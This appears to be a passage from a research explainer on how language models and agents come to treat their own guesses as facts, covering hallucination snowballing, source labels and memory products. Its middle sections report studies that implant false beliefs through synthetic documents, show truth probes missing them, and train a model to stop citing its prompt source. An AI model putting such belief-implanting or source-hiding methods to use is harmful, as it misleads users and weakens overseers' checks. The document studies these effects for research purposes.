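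One fix is for station B to divide out what station A told it and send back only 3 to 1. Judea Pearl built this into belief propagation, an algorithm from the early 1980s in which each message leaves out whatever came from its recipient. The decoders in turbo codes, an error-correction method from 1993, also pass each other only what each has added.

Belief propagation gives exact answers if the network has no loops. In a ring of three stations, A's evidence travels through B to C and then back to A. C can't divide out this evidence before sending it to A, because it came through B rather than directly from A. Engineers can remove a link to break the ring. They can also give every measurement an identifier so that stations discard any they have already counted, though this requires sending more data. Some networks run with loops anyway. Their probabilities can be far too extreme, but this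 does less harm when the engineer needs only the most probable message.

Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann's covariance intersection (1997) combines estimates without assuming that they are independent, so it can be used when nobody can trace how much information they share. Suppose one radar locates an aircraft with a variance (the average squared error) of 1 from east to west and 9 from north to south, and another radar has these variances reversed. Treating the estimates as independent gives a combined variance of 0.9 in both directions. Covariance intersection adds the inverses of the variances with weights that sum to one, here a half each, and gives 1.8. This variance is larger than necessary if the radars are independent, but the method never gives a variance that is too small for the data, however much the estimates overlap.

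Combining an estimate with itself in this way leaves it unchanged. For probabilities, the equivalent is a weighted geometric average of the odds, so combining a credence of 0.7 with a copy read back from a file still gives 0.7.

### Do language models defend their earlier mistakes?

Every answer from a language model contains a loop of this kind, because each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. An ordinary model has no step that divides out its own contribution. Researchers have tested in several ways whether this leads to errors.

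In an early study, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models gave their answer in the first word more than 95% of the time, then justified it. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as a factorisation. In a separate session, GPT-4 rejected 87% of the false claims it had made in its justifications, and ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own.

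So the models often wrote claims that they labelled false elsewhere. The prime-number questions are weaker evidence of this than the others, because the right answer was always "yes". A general tendency to answer "no" would produce both the original mistake ("no, it isn't prime") and the later correction ("no, 13 isn't a factor"). That tendency can't explain the results for the senator and flight questions, where the models first answered "yes" incorrectly and then "no" correctly.

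*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated authorship from content more directly by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then measuring how often the model still reached the right result. Across 14 open models that don't write out long reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own answer. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the drop was 41.4%. With a drop of 64.5%, a model that recovered from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of its own.

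These errors were planted, and some were as crude as a wrong answer to 1 + 1. When models' own naturally occurring, uncorrected mistakes were moved into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, a real but much smaller effect. As Tsui acknowledges, the comparison also changes both the error's apparent source and its position, because a user's error comes before a new turn while the model's own error is in the middle of an answer it is still writing.

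Tsui's results also complicate the explanation that models take their own statements as evidence. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89.3% of the gap. One word should not have had so much effect if a model became practically certain of a claim by reading it in its own output. Tsui points to the training data instead. The typical example in the ordinary instruction datasets he examined contained no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 to 170. Both causes could contribute, and the experiment doesn't show how much each does.

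*Pigeonholing* (2026) provides closer evidence of the confidence effect. It tested seven open models on hard multiple-choice science questions after planting wrong answers in the context. The models became more confident after seeing an answer there, even a wrong one, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a planted mistake. However, the mistakes came from either the user or the model's earlier turns, so much of this is a tendency to follow whatever is in the context. Some extra confidence can be reasonable when a user proposes an answer, but not when the model proposed it.

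Larger models have this problem too. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more errors after seeing their own past errors, and that increasing their size didn't help. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured the effect in long factual answers by the Qwen3 family of models. In the smallest model, a claim that a web check couldn't support made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. The figure was 1.71 in the model with 8 billion weights.

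The larger model was still more reliable overall, despite what the paper's title suggests. After a supported claim, the share of unsupported claims fell with size from 74% to 29%. Multiplying these shares by the two ratios gives the share after an unsupported one, about 80% for the smallest model and about 50% for the larger one. Chakrabarti compared claims within answers that mixed supported and unsupported ones, which removes some of the effect of hard topics but perhaps not all of it. An answer can move from a person's well-documented career to their obscure childhood, where errors would cluster without one causing the next.

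He found that the model's uncertainty about its next word rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then fell by half within one word or word fragment. A detector that relies on how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning scored the follow-up errors 28% to 34% lower than the first ones, so a checker can catch a guess most easily when the model first makes it.

Test results differ for models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Qwen3 models using this reasoning were unaffected by past errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. But *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted unhelpful thoughts into the model's current reasoning. Large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly when asked to, yet struggled to recover when the same thoughts appeared in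 their own reasoning. In 29 of 30 failures that the researchers examined, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but only within the wrong line of thought.

The placement may explain the disagreement. A model can ignore wrong answers from earlier turns by starting a fresh calculation, but this is harder when it is already halfway through one. The gains also vary by task. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some benchmarks. But on LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher, 58.4% against 54.1%.

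A developer can also remove the model's earlier replies from the context. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested this on real conversations with four models. Replacing all past replies with one-sentence summaries, or keeping only the latest exchange, often preserved the quality of the answers while using about an eighth of the context. More than a third of the users' messages made sense without any history. But a summary can still repeat a wrong claim, and dropping a reply discards any useful work in it.

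### When working something out is news

The independence argument assumes that a system has already worked out everything its data imply, which no real system has. The rules of arithmetic settle whether 10,733 is prime, so an ideal reasoner given those rules would immediately assign the claim a probability of 0 or 1. A limited reasoner has to calculate, and the result can justifiably change the probability it assigns.

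About one odd number in five of this size is prime, so the system might start with a probability of 0.22 that the number is prime. Finding that neither 3 nor 5 divides it raises the probability to 0.40, and ruling out 7 raises it to 0.47. Once the system has ruled out every prime up to 103, it has proved that the number is prime, because a composite number of this size must have a prime factor no larger than 103. The system computed all of these results from rules it already had. The statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic".

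This is consistent with the proof above, where P(W | D) is the correct probability of W given D. A limited system has only an estimate of that probability, and a calculation can improve the estimate. How strongly an output supports a claim depends on the ratio of the output's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false, judged by the system's credences before the calculation. If the claim is that 10,733 is prime, the ratio for the output "7 does not divide 10,733" is about 1.3, since a prime always passes this test and a composite number sometimes fails. The ratio is 1 if the system just writes "10,733 is prime" as a guess.

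A justification given after the answer can also have a ratio close to 1, even when it looks like a calculation. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that 10,733 factors into 3 and 3,577, whose product is 10,731. Whenever the two models tested answered wrongly, they produced some justification. If a model would write a factorisation whether or not one existed, the factorisation is not evidence that the number is composite.

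When Zhang and colleagues told the models to think step by step before answering, errors on the senator questions disappeared, and errors fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. They cite theoretical results that a model of this type can't solve such problems in the computation it does for a single word. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation, and can also bring into the context facts stored in its weights that its first answer didn't use. But an error in an early step still carried forward, so each step needs an error rate like any other report.

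Calculation can't add anything that the data don't contain. If the 1962 closure left no trace in the traffic counts, analyzing them further won't reveal it. Repeating an analysis also helps less than it seems. If a second attempt has a 50% chance of inheriting the first one's mistake, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 instead of 19, the same as for a guidebook that may have copied its source. A machine-checked proof is much stronger because the checker would reject most false steps.

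In Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, for example, a proof sketch may justify more confidence in a conjecture than the Predictor's immediate answer. The statements in the sketch affect the final probability, but none of them enters the dataset as an observation. A system that saves its working also needs to keep it separate from its observations. When it later finds "7 does not divide 10,733" in its notes, it should use the result if it no longer had it, but leave its credence unchanged if it had already taken the result into account.

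## How does a language model hold a fact it was taught?

If a language model's training text includes the register's page on the first bridge, a blog's page on the third and a novel about an imaginary bridge, the training program adjusts the same weights for all three texts. The weights have no separate place for verified facts and no label for a claim's source.

### The probability of a word and the probability of a claim

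A model's probability for the next word can differ widely from its confidence in the fact that word would state. Suppose its input is "The first bridge opened in", and it gives "1931" a probability of 0.45, "the" 0.30 and "a" 0.15. The last two could continue as "the spring of 1931" and "a thunderstorm". Someone who read the 0.45 as the model's confidence in the year would think the year was in doubt, although almost every likely continuation is compatible with 1931.

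A model can also give a high probability to a word that completes a false claim. After "Humans use only ten percent of their", it might give "brains" a probability of 0.95, because people often repeat the sentence, including on pages that debunk it.

The probability a model gives a claim also depends on the claim's wording. A model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a long sentence usually gets a much lower probability than a short one that makes the same claim. Asking "Did the first bridge open in 1931?" and reading the probability of "yes" avoids this problem. But that probability is still a prediction about text, so if the people who wrote the training text usually answered a question wrongly, the model may learn to give their wrong answer a high probability.

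### What training on a fact does

Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next word a score, called a logit. If zᵢ is the logit of word i, the word's probability is:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Training compares these probabilities with targets, written tᵢ. The target is 1 for the word that came next in the training text and 0 for all others. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

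L = −Σᵢ tᵢ log pᵢ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σᵢ tᵢzᵢ

The second form follows from the first because the targets add up to 1. To find out how the loss changes with one logit, differentiate each part. The logarithm gives pᵢ and the sum gives tᵢ, so the gradient is:

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

Training moves each logit against its gradient. With a target of 1, the gradient is p − 1, which is negative for every p below 1, so each step raises the logit. The table shows the case where the only alternative to "1931" is "1934". The lead is the logit of "1931" minus the logit of "1934".

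| Probability of "1931" | Lead | Gradient on the logit of "1931" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.1 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | −0.01 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | −0.001 |
| 1 | infinite | 0 |

The gradient reaches zero only at a probability of 1, which would take an infinite lead over the other logits. Training on the sentence therefore keeps pushing the logit up, but more weakly as the probability rises. If small gradient steps could change the logits directly, reaching 0.999 would take about ten times as many steps as reaching 0.99. In a real model, each step changes weights that also affect other sentences, and training on those sentences may push the logit back down.

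A developer could set the target at 0.999 instead. The gradient would then be zero at a lead of 6.9, and training would stop there. The remaining 0.001 would only make other words slightly more probable, which is different from storing the fact as slightly uncertain. The target would also be the same for the register's claim and the blog's unless the developer set it separately for each source.

Now suppose that 70 pages in the training text give 1931 and 30 give 1934, all in the same words. The average gradient for "1931" is p − 0.7, so training settles at 0.7. It would settle there even if one careless author had written the first of the 30 pages and the other 29 had copied it. In a Bayesian update a known copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and changes nothing, but in training each copy pushes the logits as hard as an original. (The formula has no term for the author, so this also applies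 to text the model wrote itself.)

### Why clean data still leads to errors

Removing every false sentence from the training text would not be enough to make a model accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on a model's errors by comparing writing true statements with recognising them.

Let V be the set of plausible valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. A test for recognising validity draws half its statements from the error-free training distribution and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test if it counts a statement as valid whenever the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that:

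share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (share misclassified) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary training keeps δ small. If the model misclassifies 10% of the test examples, and |V|/|E| and δ are each 0.01, at least 18% of what it generates must be wrong.

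Birthdays show why some facts are hard to recognise. A person's name gives almost no clue to the date, and only one of 365 possible dates is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after training on that text. Their result builds on I. J. Good's method of using the share of items seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

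The limit doesn't apply equally to every model. A model that always answered "I don't know" or only recited its training text would make no errors, but it would be a poor model of language, and training favors models that fit language well.

Developers then train the model further to be a useful assistant, which could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The guess that the second bridge opened in 1934, with its credence of 0.15, therefore earns 0.15 points on average, which is more than admitting ignorance earns. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.70 points on average.

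"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the main benchmarks should change their scoring, because adding a few separate tests for made-up claims would leave the incentive to guess in place. The habit of guessing can be strong enough to override instructions. In the paper's example, the model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

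### Putting a fact in on purpose

False facts are useful for studying what a model's weights hold, because researchers know exactly when the model learned them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. Some were plausible recent events, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

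They compared three methods:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive instructions asserting the fact, and the researchers used the most effective one. This leaves the weights unchanged.
- **Direct editing.** A program called AlphaEdit changed the weights that link a subject to an answer, for example from 350°F to 450°F for baking a cake.
- **Synthetic documents.** Another model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. The researchers trained the model on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

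Direct editing did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a story without producing a coherent whole. Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

When the researchers challenged the model, the prompted model often gave up the fact, while the model trained on documents usually kept it, except for some facts that contradicted basic knowledge. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

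Longer reasoning didn't help much either. In tests on the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, at most about 10% of answers switched positions partway through. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they have already learned.

The experiment closest to training on the bare fact replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, keeping the total at 40,000 texts. Models trained on the paraphrases did about as well on direct questions about the fact, but much worse on questions that depended on it indirectly. A model can therefore answer "450°F" reliably without using that temperature when it plans a bakery, and a builder who checks only the direct question would miss this.

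Models usually learned the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million word fragments. Even then, a model's answers could depend on the task. A model trained on the gravity claim used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. No single level of confidence in the claim, stored in its weights, determined both answers.

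Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with probes, which are small programs trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). A probe trained on general knowledge classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. This happened whether the falsehoods were implanted through prompting or through documents.

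A stricter probe, trained specifically to tell falsehoods from truths across different topics, did better. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and the probe caught most of the false ones. But when they used synthetic documents to implant the facts, it missed all the events dated after the model's original training data and three of the five from before. The model didn't necessarily disbelieve the facts the probe caught, because the probe might have picked up on quirks of synthetic documents, such as more words expressing surprise.

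A claim in the context is easier to trace than one in the weights, because the model can cite the text that contains it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to remove this ability through training, so that a single model would treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. This would help with safety tests that depend on a false belief. Before training, when the 8-billion-weight model answered in line with such a fact, its answer almost always identified the source.

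Researchers trained a language model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the prompt before each document. They then tested the model on new facts, counting only answers that used the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 0.09 to 0.65 with 100 training facts and to 0.86 with 10,000. The trained model was more likely to abandon a fact when challenged than models trained on documents about a single fact, but it was better at telling real things from fictional ones, an ability that training on a single fact had damaged.

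A further round of training rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger warn that this makes their main measure harder to trust, since a model can learn to stop naming a source without changing what it would otherwise treat as true. The result also matters for preserving provenance, because it shows that training can remove a model's habit of citing a source even while the source is still in its context.

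### Do models separate knowledge, belief and guesses?

Someone's belief is a fact about that person, whether or not the belief is true. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models distinguish what a person believes from what is true. They collected 500 true sentences from ten fields, altered each to make a false one, and built 13,000 questions across 13 kinds of task. They gave these questions to fifteen models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.

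In one task, the user states a belief and then asks whether she holds it, so the correct answer is always yes. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but only 54.4% when it was false. When a user said she believed that "octothorpe" was another name for the % sign and asked whether she believed this, GPT-4o addressed the word's meaning instead of her belief and answered no, because the word refers to the # sign.

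Accuracy was 80.7% for false beliefs held by a third person, so the models could often make the distinction but didn't apply it consistently. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. The test concerns beliefs stated in the question, so it doesn't show whether a model can tell its own knowledge from its guesses.

Probes can address that more directly, but a probe with only two classes must classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) added a third class, "neither", and tested it on 16 open models. They found a signal for these statements distinct from those for true and false ones. This signal could help a system flag claims it has no information about. It is less useful for a guess with a credence of 0.7, which rests on some information, unlike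 a claim about an invented city.

A model can recognise a fact that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. They tested each fact by asking for the answer and by asking whether a suggested answer was right. The models learned to judge suggested answers before they could give the answer. The gap did not appear in the training loss, so a developer watching only the loss would miss it.

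When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed quickly. Their ability to judge those answers declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models.

They then rewrote the training sentences to give a different answer for each fact. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both answers when asked about each separately. A truth maintenance system would trace the conclusions that depended on an old claim and withdraw them. Here nothing had explicitly contradicted the old answer, and for some facts, such as a cure for a disease, both answers could be true. But a bridge has only one opening year, so accepting both answers would be a contradiction, and asking only "Did it open in 1931?" would not reveal it.

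Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in large commercial models, using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could both recognise and produce many recent, widely reported values. They could sometimes recognise less widely reported values but not produce them. For lottery numbers, the models were not fully reliable at both tasks in any year.

### Can training teach a model which sources to trust?

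Ordinary training text has few explicit labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark for media literacy in language models, points out that training mixes documents from many sources without metadata, so a model has to tell them apart mainly by superficial features of style. Style can distinguish a register entry from a novel, but not from a careful forgery or a guess that a model writes in the register's format.

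People face a similar problem. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay argue that a memory usually comes without a label giving its origin, so people infer it from the memory's qualities. Memories of things people saw tend to have more colour, sound and sense of place, while memories of things they imagined tend to include more traces of the mental effort of imagining them. This usually works, but someone who imagined an event vividly and with little effort may later remember it as something that happened.

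*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions of invented aliases for famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The reliable tag marked definitions that always agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, for instance that xyz was a queen, and the unreliable tag marked definitions that never did.

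The second stage of training used only definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were right. The model later answered questions about these aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The tags were initially meaningless strings, so the model must have learned from their record in the first stage to treat them differently.

The effect was small but consistent, and it grew as the tags became more reliable. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model took in false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. However, when asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers couldn't explain this exception.

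The label on a source can affect how much a model learns from it and still be hard to recover afterwards. In the standard setup, a simple probe could not identify from the model's activations which tag an alias had come with, though it could when the alias came before the tag in the definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only artificial data, and they say the effect still needs testing on the kind of text that real models learn from.

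The synthetic-document experiments are less encouraging. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody, but this made no clear difference to how strongly the model adopted them. They also put a notice at the top of each document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The notice weakened the model's adoption only of claims that contradicted basic knowledge, although the model could easily recognise the notice and judge the documents false when asked.

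These results can be reconciled. In the tag experiment, other training text showed the model that one source was unreliable. The synthetic documents all told the same story, so learning it helped the model predict their words, with or without a notice. Training on conversations in which an instruction told the model to pretend the false facts were true did keep it from adopting them, and it stopped asserting them once the instruction was removed. LawZero's plan to label who said what therefore also needs training that teaches the model to use the labels.

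Labels can also let a model name its source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on 100,000 documents about invented people. Each document had an identifier, and they taught the model to answer a question and then give the identifier of the supporting document. They tested it on documents it had never practised citing.

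The model could rarely cite the right document when the identifier appeared only at the start or end of a document. With the identifier after every sentence, it answered 88.8% of questions correctly, compared with 80.9% without identifiers, and named the right document first for 47.3% of its correct answers, so it got both the answer and the source right for about 42% of all questions. Repeating the identifiers also increased the amount of training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

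Khalifa and colleagues found a less demanding arrangement that put the identifier only at the end of the document. The model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it, which adds work to each answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn to cite. Each fact appeared in just one document, so the experiment didn't test how a model handles conflicting sources or whether it gives more weight to reliable ones.

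Later work has used coarser labels. *MAPLE* (2026) trained models on news articles labelled with details such as their web addresses, and found a modest but consistent benefit for questions whose answers depend on location. The web address was probably the most useful detail, since it can reveal the country and the outlet. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind a response, because giving every training example its own identifier would take too much computation. A developer can use the name to find and remove a bad dataset. But if a dataset mixes register entries with a model's guesses, its name doesn't show whether the response came from an entry or a guess.

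## How do an agent's guesses turn into facts in its memory?

An agent's external memory can store each note's source and how confident the agent is in it. But a program usually rewrites conversations into short notes before saving them, which can leave a guess in the same form as a checked fact.

Suppose a user asks about the second bridge, and the agent replies that it has no record but guesses around 1934, based on the steelwork. The table shows what happens to this guess in an imaginary memory system.

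| Step | What the system holds | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | "I have no record, but the steelwork suggests about 1934" | Nothing |
| Extraction | "The second bridge probably opened in 1934" | The reason for the guess, and the lack of a record |
| Consolidation | "The second bridge opened in 1934" | The doubt |
| Retrieval | The same sentence, listed beside "The first bridge opened in 1931" | Any visible difference from a register entry |
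| Action | "Book the ninety-year inspection of the second bridge" | The year itself |

Extraction picks out the statements worth keeping, and consolidation rewrites them and merges them with existing notes. Many products use a language model to do both in one step. If the agent also saves the booking, a later search will find two notes that fit 1934. A program that treats them as separate reports will count the guess twice.

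Developers accept these losses because full conversations are long and expensive to reread. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Lossy to Verified* that the program has to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question. If it shortens "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", an agent can't say whether a snack is safe. They tested several systems on LoCoMo, a set of questions about ten very long conversations. Systems that relied on written summaries or extracted facts failed on 15% to 23% of the questions because they had left out evidence in the full log.

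### What memory products keep

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave casual remarks about a fictional employee to two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, and to a plain store that saves every message word for word. One remark was "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products saved her new role as a settled fact every time and left out who had reported it. mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" from an aside in a message about a broken coffee machine.

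Kwon says the products turn hedged remarks into confident facts, but the headline rates, 100% for both products and 0% for the plain store, measure lost attribution. The plain store was almost certain to score 0%, because it saves the speaker with each message. In a separate count, four or five out of five stored claims had no marker of doubt for each of the four language models that did mem0's rewriting. However, none of the five remarks listed in the paper contains a word such as "probably", so the models had no explicit doubt to remove.

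A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did include explicit hedges, using twelve invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it stored 11 of 12 rumours as flat facts. It also dropped the speaker from all 12 attributed claims, although it kept the original messages as well. The evidence that these products lose the source of a claim is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose every kind of doubt.

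Hedging also has little effect on search results. Memory products usually search by converting each statement into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. On the scale Kwon used, where identical statements score 1, "Alice is probably an admin" scored 0.91 for similarity to "Alice's clearance is admin". A confident paraphrase scored 0.90, and a denial scored 0.78. A search for Alice's role would therefore rank hedged and confident notes about equally. A simple probe could still use the same numbers to separate hedged from confident statements perfectly, so a developer could in principle recover the difference if the hedge had survived the rewriting.

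### What agents act on

Kwon tested how much the wording of a note matters by putting notes directly into the contexts of five models. Each model had to decide Alice's requests for files and systems that required viewer, editor, admin or owner access. It could grant a request, deny it, or escalate it if it couldn't reliably determine her level. Alice was a viewer, but every note indicated that she was an admin. The table gives the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

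| Wording of the false note | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat claim | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat claim that "a user states" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| Flat claim from the "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| "Probably" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| "Rumor has it" | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
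| "Recorded but never verified" | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% is the share of requests that an admin could make and a viewer couldn't, so a model that treats the note as certain would score 81%. Apart from Haiku, the models treated a user's unsupported claim almost exactly like an official record. A system that weighed sources by their hit rates and false-alarm rates would have very different scores in those two rows.

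People tend to say "probably" when they are less sure, so it is reasonable to pay attention to wording that the speaker chose. After consolidation, the wording is a language model's, and a sentence without "probably" no longer shows that anybody was sure. When the agent still treats such a sentence as certain, it makes much the same mistake as a model that reads its own guess as an expert's choice.

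In a reversed test, Alice was an admin but an unhedged note called her a viewer. All three models tested wrongly refused her legitimate requests every time, so a general willingness to grant requests doesn't explain the results. The pattern also appeared when models approved expenses using a note that overstated the remaining budget. All five models wrongly approved the same 38% of requests, whether the figure had no source or came from a user or the system of record. Hedges worked less well in this test. GPT-4o-mini kept approving expenses when the note said "probably" or "rumor has it", and stopped only when the note described the figure as never reconciled.

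Some hedges had almost no effect. Four of the five models acted on "Alice is reportedly an admin" exactly as they acted on the same claim without "reportedly". The written reasons GPT-4o-mini and Llama gave for granting such requests never mentioned the doubt, while Sonnet's mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases. These reasons may not reflect what determined the decisions. The strongest model in the study, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests on hearsay, so newer agents may handle hedges better than the table suggests.

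Another of Kwon's tests is closer to an agent reading back its own guesses. Each model read a note that it had already concluded that the answer to a problem was a certain number. The number was wrong, and the model had none of the working. The models repeated the number in 50% to 100% of 16 cases, depending on the model. When the note described the number as recorded earlier and never verified, they repeated it in 0% to 81% of cases.

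A note can also become false even if no one guessed. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice really had become an admin and later lost the role. When the conversation mentioned the loss, both products recorded it, and Sonnet wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the loss happened outside the conversation, both products still listed Alice as an admin, and Sonnet wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's notes and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

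A memory program can't record a change that never appears in its input, but it can record the date when the old fact was stored. An agent needs that date to estimate whether the fact is still true. If 2% of employees change roles each month, for example, a role stored a year ago has a probability of about 0.78 of still being current. In Kwon's printed examples, mem0 stored an approximate date, while LangMem stored "last week", which can't be converted to a date once the conversation's date is lost.

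### Labels, general distrust and a second source

One possible remedy is to label each note "unverified". Kwon tried this with false notes, then with true ones. For the true notes, the right response was to decide the request normally.

| Model | False note, no label: wrong grants | False note with label: wrong grants | True note with label: requests needlessly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 18% | 42% |
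| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 33% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 77% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% |

The two Claude models heeded the label most, and they also escalated the most requests that they should have decided themselves. This is a natural result of giving true and false notes the same label. If every note has the label, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it can make an agent more cautious in general but can't help it tell which notes are false.

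It is less clear why GPT-4o-mini and Qwen ignored the label. Kwon suggests that a model can easily ignore a warning added to a confident statement, so the doubt has to be part of the statement. But both models did stop at the note worded "recorded but never verified", which also puts its warning after the claim. The exact wording evidently matters, but the experiment doesn't show why.

A stronger instruction told the agents that the note was unreliable and that they should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero in all five models, but all five also escalated every request when the note was true. They were following the instruction correctly, because every decision depended on the note, which was their only information about Alice's access.

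Kwon then gave three of the models a staff directory as well. They decided all the requests correctly and escalated none, and the plain false note no longer misled them, even without a warning. The prompt described the directory as authoritative, and the directory was always right. The result shows that the models can follow a better source when they know which one it is, but not whether they can weigh two unreliable sources. The directory also has to be independent of the agent's own notes.

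When there is no second source, keeping the original doubt helps more than labelling everything. Kwon told the note-writing model to keep hedges, attributions and words such as "last week". For hearsay, this cut wrong grants from 45% to 10% and raised the share of requests the agent escalated from 35% to 70%. Unlike a blanket label, these hedges appear only where the speaker expressed doubt. Notes based on confident statements stayed confident, and the agent acted on them without error or escalation.

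These results come from one independent researcher's tests on small sets of handmade cases. The models ran with randomness turned off, so each percentage is an exact result for those cases, not an estimate for agents in general. Kwon chose access decisions because they make an agent's reliance on a note easy to see. The study doesn't measure how often agents in real use act on an outdated or over-confident note.

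### When the cited evidence doesn't cover the memory

A program can cite a source for every memory and still save claims that the conversation never supported. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that language models had written from two collections of long conversations, LoCoMo and HaluMem-Medium. They first compared each memory with only the passages its writer had cited, then repeated the comparison with up to twelve more passages that a keyword search found in the earlier conversation. They didn't count earlier memories from the same conversation as independent evidence, so the system's own notes couldn't support one another.

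The cited passages did not sufficiently support 42.5% of the LoCoMo memories and 51% of the others. The additional passages supplied the missing support in about 60% of these cases, so most of these memories had incomplete citations. Between 17% and 21% of all the memories remained unsupported. The search may have missed some support. Language models made most of the judgments, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

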